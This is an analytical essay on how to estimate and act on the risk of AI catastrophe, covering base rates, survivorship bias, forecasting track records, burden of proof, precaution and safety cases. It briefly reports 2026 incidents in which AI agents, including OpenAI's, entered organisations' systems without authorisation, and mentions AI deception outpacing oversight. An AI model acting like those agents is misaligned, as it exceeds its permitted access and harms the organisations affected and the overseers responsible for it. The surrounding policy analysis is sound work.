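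The coin example works because the tosses are independent, which the steps to an AI catastrophe may not be. The essay also says that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 *or* 1. If so, a middling estimate is suspect, but the size of the system doesn't show whether the right estimate is very low or very high. The historical pattern is better evidence, and it would be a good reason for calm if AI progress slowed early enough. But improvements in steam engines became harder to find only after steam had far outclassed human muscle, and AI could meet diminishing returns at a level well above human ability. A reader of the essay asked why the disappearance of the other hominids did not count as evidence, which brings the argument back to the dispute over which reference class to use.

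### What survivors cannot observe

Any historian who examines humanity's record will find that humanity survived, whether the past risks were tiny or enormous, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Suppose inventions are either all safe, with a 0.01% chance each of killing everyone, or all dangerous, with a 5% chance each, and someone starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Humanity would survive a hundred safe inventions 99% of the time and a hundred dangerous ones 0.6% of the time. If she treats survival as ordinary evidence, she becomes more than 99% confident that inventions are safe. If she thinks survival is no evidence, because she could not have observed anything else, she stays at 50%.

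Philosophers disagree about which response is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The example suggests that survival has some value as evidence. It applies less well to people born long after a danger had passed, because they would never have existed if the catastrophe had happened.

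Smaller disasters and near misses largely avoid this problem because they leave witnesses. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. That year looks safe if we count only extinctions, so including near misses makes the decades without a nuclear war less reassuring. There are few such events to count for AI. titotal thinks that a curve fitted to deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the curve would describe present systems, and people are worried about later ones.

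Selection also distorts the list of successor species. People trace human ancestry back from the only surviving lineage, so every earlier species along it has disappeared. If a more intelligent species died out while a less intelligent neighbour survived, it is missing from the list because it left no descendants. Looking back from the present can therefore make inventions seem safer than they were, and make it seem that more intelligent species replaced less intelligent ones more regularly than they did.

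### Choosing a class when the process is changing

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any reference class exists for extinction by AI, but they offer a useful test for reference classes in general. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay as republished in 2026, they write that an estimate's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones. A repeated coin toss is an almost perfect case. The Yellowstone figure is fairly good because much the same geology that produced the earlier eruptions is still at work, but it would be a poor guide if engineers started drilling into the magma.

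By this test, a shared mechanism matters more than a shared label such as "invention" or "species". Having many cases also helps, but large classes often lack a shared mechanism. Most of the hundred inventions work quite differently from AI, while cases in which people created capable agents are more similar but few. It also helps to choose the class before calculating its base rate, because otherwise a person can keep trying classes until one gives the figure she already had in mind.

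Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of an event is the same in every case. If each AI system is more capable than the last, a run of harmless systems is more like a patient taking increasing doses of a new drug. Safe early doses may reveal something about how the drug works, but they don't show that the next dose is safe. Even if the chance is constant, a low yearly default can add up to a substantial risk over a century, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly this happens.

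Change also makes the status quo default ambiguous. "Things will go on as before" can mean that AI will stay about as capable as it is now, or that it will keep improving at the present rate. These readings correspond to the two simple rules that the tournament's forecasters failed to beat. For AI, the first would be reassuring, but the second suggests a higher risk, because ten more years of improvement at the present rate would lead to systems unlike any that people have lived with.

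Humanity's past survival still gives some support to a low default where the causes of that survival are still present. Billions of people live in very different places, and governments and companies usually react when something starts to hurt them. Both have protected humanity from many kinds of shock, but they are less reassuring against an opponent that could anticipate the reaction, because few earlier shocks involved such an opponent.

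### How status quo forecasts about AI have fared

The 2022 tournament is a good test of whether careful forecasters expected too little change. Four of its questions were about AI's performance on benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred.

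| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these results less than a 10% chance, and the experts about 25%. But both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, by a factor of at least thirty. Someone who always bet against change would have done well on hydrogen and carbon removal but badly on AI.

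Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than it looked. Even so, the median expert had expected AI to take about five years to reach that score.

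Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

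He had underestimated progress too. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He attributes much of the error to his doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would last, which often led him to pick a number halfway between the new trend and the slower old one. Expecting a return to normal is usually sensible, but in this case the faster trend continued.

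The status quo default has done much better on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. The AI companies' revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Forecasters have therefore underestimated the technology and its sales, but most have so far been right about the wider economy.

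People who worry about AI have a mixed record of their own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 forecasters. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later. The full group's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on one cybersecurity test and slightly overestimated it on a test of routine programming. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high" that year, which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

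Errors in forecasting what AI can do don't show that catastrophe is likely. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about long-range risks. A forecaster who was wrong about the olympiad may have been too confident that dangerous AI was far away, but distance is only one reason for a low estimate. When superforecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1%, so a much higher estimate requires evidence about control and harm as well as the speed of AI progress.

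### Warnings that came to nothing

Some predictions of danger have also failed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People have since used more capable models for all three purposes, so the concern, which was never about extinction, was partly right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it.

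Alexander has argued that failed warnings of this sort often prove little. He imagines a critic complaining that safety researchers worried about AI trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, and now 10²⁵. In the discussion that followed on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked for an actual prediction of AI danger that had turned out false. Another thought false predictions should count against the people who made them, but did not know where to find one. This second reader thought warnings about everyday harms had mostly come true, while warnings about superhuman AI were too vague to be proved false.

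How much a quiet period should lower an estimate of danger depends on when the danger was expected. Alexander's example is Fidel Castro, whose survival to 90 was no sign that he was immortal, though survival to 150 would have been. Another reader considered someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. One quiet day should hardly change her mind, but after 990 her confidence that the event will happen within the 1,000 days should have fallen to about 50%.

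The calculation is easy because she named a deadline. People who warn about AI seldom do, and it isn't obvious whether to count years, computing power or the amount of training data. The harmlessness of GPT-2 is almost no evidence against those who expected catastrophe only from AI more capable than humans, but those who expected trouble from each new system should have lowered their estimate after every release that caused none.

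In 2026, AI agents entered the systems of real organisations without permission. People worried about catastrophe could treat these incidents as the first cases of capable agents acting beyond what their makers had authorised, a much more relevant reference class than ploughs or steam engines. Sceptics could reply that people discovered the intrusions, the damage was limited and developers paused some of their work, much as societies have responded to earlier dangers. The agents did not keep control against a determined effort to stop them, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether people could recover from a worse escape.

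## Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, each side can tell the other to prove its case. The side with the burden of proof has to supply evidence or argument, and if nobody does, the other side's view stands. The idea comes from the courts, where it governs a decision. A juror who sees a 70% chance that the defendant is guilty should vote to acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. She can still believe that he is probably guilty, and she might sensibly refuse to let him look after her children.

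A burden of proof on action, like the one that governs a juror's vote, determines whether restricting AI or pressing ahead with it needs justification. A burden on belief would determine what credence to hold when nobody has proved anything. It is easy to confuse the two, for example by treating an argument that governments need strong reasons to restrict AI as proof that AI is safe.

Societies assign the burden of proof differently from field to field. An American drug company has to show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, the government bore the burden for decades. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, and two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. The judges could rule this way without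 doubting that asbestos causes cancer.

### What to believe when nobody has proved anything

The argument from ignorance is the mistake of calling a claim false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. "Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so it won't" has the same form as "Nobody has proved that AI is safe, so it will kill everyone". Both premises are true today, but the conclusions contradict each other, so this form of argument must be faulty.

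Scott Alexander discusses the first version in his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that when people worried that the new coronavirus in Wuhan might spread between humans, doctors found no study on the question and announced that there was no evidence. When asked for evidence that the virus *couldn't* spread, they said they didn't need any, because that was the null hypothesis. Alexander names nobody and is plainly caricaturing, but the World Health Organization did report on 14 January 2020 that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. A leading Chinese expert confirmed such transmission six days later.

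A null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test is designed to reject, usually that something has no effect. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced the term, insisted that an experiment could disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. Suppose a drug is either safe or harms one patient in a hundred. If it is harmful, a trial with 20 patients has an 82% chance of finding no harm, while a trial with 500 has less than a 1% chance. Someone who began with a 10% credence that the drug was harmful should lower it to about 8% if the small trial finds no harm, and to below 0.1% if the large one finds none.

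Finding nothing is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found the danger. Nobody had yet studied the coronavirus properly, so the lack of studies showing that it passed between people meant very little, and doctors knew that two related viruses, SARS and MERS, did. If the danger from AI comes only from much more capable systems, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, like the result of the small trial.

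If nobody has evidence that a drug cures cancer, Alexander assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't. That low probability comes from a base rate, so anyone who assigns a near-zero probability to an AI catastrophe also needs a relevant base rate, or some other reason.

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a related principle, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In the discussion of Chappell's 1%, fergusq relied on it and added that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. Bayes' theorem makes the principle precise. Someone whose prior is one in a million should reach even odds only after evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from one in a million to 1% requires a ratio of about 10,000, but moving from 0.1% to 1% requires a ratio of only about ten, which a couple of moderately informative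 findings could supply.

The principle is sound, but it applies only after somebody has decided how extraordinary the claim is. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study agreed on the principle but disagreed about how extraordinary the claim was. A person can also think that AI is fairly likely to arrive but that AI killing everyone would be extraordinary. She then needs a reason for calling that claim extraordinary, and the lack of proof isn't enough, because nobody has proved that people will keep control either.

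### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023, soon after his post about radical agnosticism, Tyler Cowen asked for a paper in a refereed scientific journal that used a formal model, or one fitted to data, to show that the risk from AGI was fairly high. He asked GPT-4 and several people he thought ought to know, but got no example he could accept. He had looked at Carlsmith's six-step report but said it was not close to what he wanted. He reasoned that if the chance of disaster was 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and that people who think the whole world is at stake should be desperate to do it.

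He repeated the demand on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. According to the extracts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he compared AI with Covid and climate change, where anyone can examine a model's assumptions and researchers test the models against data. He said that about 20 years of serious discussion of AGI had not produced a single model. The episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) also puts a burden of proof on those who want action. It gives his view that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state for a risk that is far from certain.

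A formal model would be useful because people building one have to write down assumptions that an essay can leave vague. Cowen avoided the argument from ignorance, since he said that the missing papers did not make the claims wrong. But he invited young readers to draw an inference from the absence of those papers. That inference depends on the assumption that such papers would exist if the danger were real, but few academics worked on the question in 2023.

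Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, agreed that people working on alignment had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of one peer-reviewed paper making the case and had another under review. But he didn't think a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes was a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who accepted this would want more research, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. This reasoning supports more research, but someone proposing to halt AI development would need to show more.

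One person answered the challenge with a simple model in which alignment at first improves, then rapidly gets worse once AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The builder reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. Cowen was right, because the result follows from what the builder assumed about deception. Another commenter thought any mathematical model at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", borrowing a phrase from Hayek's Nobel lecture.

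The phrase is awkward for Cowen, who had himself appealed to Hayek. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can build a model of them that deserves much trust, so his own view implies that nobody can supply the model he asked for. He could answer that this is why nobody should claim a 30% risk. That answer has some force against confident high estimates, but he has offered no model for his own low estimate either.

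In his comparison, Cowen also sets a higher standard for AI than some other dangers meet. Researchers can model how a virus spreads, but they have to make rough assumptions about how the public will react. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has a reliable equation for whether a government will decide to build a bomb, so officials use war games and expert judgement. Cowen could fairly ask for formal models of the technical steps, such as whether training produces deceptive systems, and for explicit reasoning about the political ones.

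### Reasons the public can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but they argue from political principle. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. When a government acts on a probability, people don't have that choice. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explanations matter most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly.

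Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle to the estimates themselves, which is why they leave aside possible bias towards low figures. They explain in a footnote that the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to answer worries about upward bias: "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric." If anyone demanded restrictions on the basis of low estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny for downward bias.

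As a rule about action, this is a serious argument. A ban on releasing open models would certainly harm researchers and small companies now, for protection that nobody can measure. But leaving developers alone also affects people who have no choice. If an AI system did kill millions, most of the dead would never have agreed to the risk. John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of individual liberty, accepted that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. A reasonable person can reject the belief that AI is safe enough to build, just as she can reject the belief that it is too dangerous. The principle therefore protects developers only if the default is their freedom to build rather than other people's freedom from the risk.

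The asymmetry would be a mistake as a rule about belief. An auditor who corrected only the overstated items in a company's accounts would get a total that was too low. Narayanan and Kapoor are examining the case for restrictions, so they can reasonably concentrate on its weak points. But a reader who wants to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe has to look for errors on both sides.

#### Policies for every level of risk

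Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander replied in the comments that uncertainty is a problem for their position too. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can they be confident that restrictions would probably increase it? He was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help on balance if the risk is high.

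His second point is that the test is biased. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as a law that halves its probability, and count the law's cost as 1. If the risk is 0.1%, the law prevents an expected loss of only 0.05. If the risk is 10%, it prevents an expected loss of 5. Passing the law when the risk is 0.1% therefore wastes 0.95, while rejecting it when the risk is 10% gives up a net gain of 4. Requiring every policy to pay off at negligible risk rules out this law in advance, along with any other costly measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe. Requiring every policy to be adequate at high risk would instead rule out doing little.

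Some measures satisfy Englander as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. Better computer security, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reporting would be useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. They are a good place to begin, but they may not be enough if the risk is high.

To reject restrictions altogether, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence about what restrictions do. In their later essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argued that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and create single points of failure, and that governments should instead make society better at withstanding misuse and accidents. Another reader of the 2024 essay complained that people who favour restrictions seldom consider their drawbacks. Both are legitimate objections to a restrictive law, but they depend on specific claims about its effects, which need evidence just as claims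 about AI do.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law offers a way to place the burden of proof on the other side. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. That only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, goes much further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

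Such a heavy burden of proof would be absurd for most inventions, since nobody can prove in advance that a new bicycle will hurt no one. In 2014, Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and four co-authors therefore required near-certainty of safety only for actions that might cause ruin, meaning a loss that spreads across a whole system and that nobody can recover from. They reasoned partly that later gains can offset ordinary losses but not ruin, so even small risks of ruin become dangerous when repeated. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk of ruin once will probably be fine, but after 1,000 such risks the chance of having avoided ruin is only about 37%.

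Taleb and his co-authors also argue that doubt about the models is a reason for more caution, the opposite of Cowen's conclusion. This makes sense when the harm could be too great for people to survive and the possible benefit is limited. But their main example was genetically modified crops, which they wanted to restrict severely. Two years later the American National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found no sign that food from these crops was riskier to eat than other food. Taleb's group could reply that decades without disaster are little evidence against rare disasters, but then it is hard to see what a seed company could do to satisfy them.

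#### When precaution is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm also forbids many precautions. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then heated their homes less, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

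Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators cannot assign a probability to a potentially catastrophic danger, he thinks they may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as they consider the costs and who bears them.

A rule that looks only at the worst outcome is hard to apply to AI. The worst outcome of building advanced AI is human extinction, and the worst outcome of restricting it may be the same. An engineered plague might kill everyone when advanced AI could have produced a cure in time, or a less careful developer might build a dangerous system in secret. The rule would then reject both options or rank them equally. To choose between them, a regulator has to judge which disaster is more likely, which requires the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid.

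Taleb's side could answer that humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for some 3,000 centuries, so they cannot be very likely to destroy it in the next century, while there is no such record for superhuman AI. This is a good reply about natural dangers, but it doesn't cover engineered germs or nuclear war, which are also new.

### Making developers produce the evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a more modest argument in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025). They value evidence, but they warn that requiring a very high standard of it for regulation leads governments to neglect some kinds of risk. Evidence is easiest to gather on harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and companies decide how much outsiders can learn about their systems. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies around 1990 called for more evidence to delay regulation.

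The history doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are academics who often criticise the AI industry. But Casper and colleagues sensibly conclude that a government that wants evidence-based policy should begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of powerful models, independent assessments and reports of incidents. These measures are far less burdensome than halting development, so they need much less justification. They also place the duty to produce evidence on those best able to do so, since an outsider can't test a model that a company keeps to itself.

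#### Safety cases

Some industries require operators to make the case that their systems are safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators required the operator of each offshore installation to submit a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developers of the most advanced AI, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In that paper, "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable, which is a lower standard than the near-certainty that Taleb requires.

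A developer might argue that its AI system lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe, or that monitoring would stop it in time even if it tried. The developer has to support each claim with tests and answer the obvious objections. This reverses Cowen's demand, because whoever wants to proceed has to set out the model of what could go wrong.

OpenAI adopted part of this approach after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

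A safety case also has an obvious weakness, which is that the people who write it want to go ahead. An official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to guard against this. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team has to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

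By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. It had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the September proposals would be enough, but he thought carrying them out fully would put the company "miles ahead" of where it was.

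#### Who judges, and by what standard

A burden of proof means little unless someone can decide whether a party has met it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own executives make the final decision, although an internal oversight committee can see the documents and auditors can check them. The Business Times reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company has called for such rules, including independent assessments. But in an earlier OpenAI blueprint, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the role of the government's evaluators was to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". A developer that judges its own argument has accepted a duty to explain itself, which is less than a burden of proof.

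Letting a government decide creates a different problem if officials have no standard to apply. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on the American government's 2026 restrictions on new models, argues that officials seemed not to know what a company would have to show, so they would refuse every request for a general release. The essay accepts that the danger of catastrophe is serious and favors a published standard.

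In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until people's ability to monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed similar industry-wide limits and pointed out that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A perplexity limit can determine when a developer has to prove something, but perplexity measures ability rather than danger, so developers would still have to agree on what counts as proof.

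Requiring very strict proof that a superhuman system is safe would amount to a ban, because under radical uncertainty nobody can list everything that might go wrong with it. Likewise, nobody can produce the tested model of extinction that Cowen asked for. If both sides set standards that no one can meet, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, whatever the actual risk.

### How the stakes set the standard

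One way to avoid impossible standards is to ask how bad each kind of mistake would be. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a juror should convict only when her credence in guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A homeowner can justify buying fire insurance with a far lower credence that there will be a fire.

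The same reasoning applies to measures against an AI catastrophe. A measure's expected benefit is the probability of catastrophe, times the loss, times the share of the risk that the measure removes. It is worth its cost when

probability > cost / (loss × share of risk removed).

If a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing 100 units, it is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(100 × 0.5), or 2%. For a second measure that costs the same but removes only a fifth of the risk, the probability has to be above 5%. Someone who puts the probability at 3% should support the first measure and oppose the second, so whether 3% is high enough to act on depends on the measure.

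The cost of a precaution should include any dangers it creates. Suppose the first measure would also delay AI that could lower the risk of an equally bad catastrophe from other causes by half a percentage point. That adds 0.5 to the cost (0.5% of 100) and raises the threshold from 2% to 3%, so the person with a 3% credence would only break even by supporting it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk from AI, the share of risk removed is negative, and no credence is high enough to justify such a measure on these grounds. Any later measure also has to be worthwhile at the risk that remains, which is 1.5% once the first measure has halved the original 3%.

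Thresholds depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss is 2,000 units instead of 100, the measure that removes half the risk is worthwhile above 0.1%, so even the median sceptic in the 2023 study, who put the risk at 0.12%, should support it. Counting all the generations that extinction would prevent can make the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They add that with billions of lives at stake, a 1% estimate already seems to call for drastic measures, so they want good grounds for that estimate.

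Their worry is strongest when the estimates are very low. Changing how a survey asks its question can lower the median answer by a factor of 600,000, so nobody should reorganise society because an estimate is one in a million rather than one in a billion. The worry is weaker around 1%, where Chappell's case rests on some evidence and many useful measures cost little.

Economists have started to model how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the extra consumption that AI might bring against the risk of extinction. Under many standard assumptions, each further gain in consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, and in some models even unlimited wealth has only a limited value. People should then accept little risk of extinction to get richer. But if AI also lengthens lives, the gain and the loss are both in years of life, and a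 much larger risk can be worth taking. This is partly the kind of formal model Cowen wanted, but it concerns how much risk to accept and doesn't estimate how large the risk is.

Under the formula, each side has to defend a specific estimate. Someone who proposes a restriction has to estimate how much of the risk it would remove, since a high credence in catastrophe can't justify a law that wouldn't work. An opponent who says the restriction would cost too much or make things worse has to support that estimate too.
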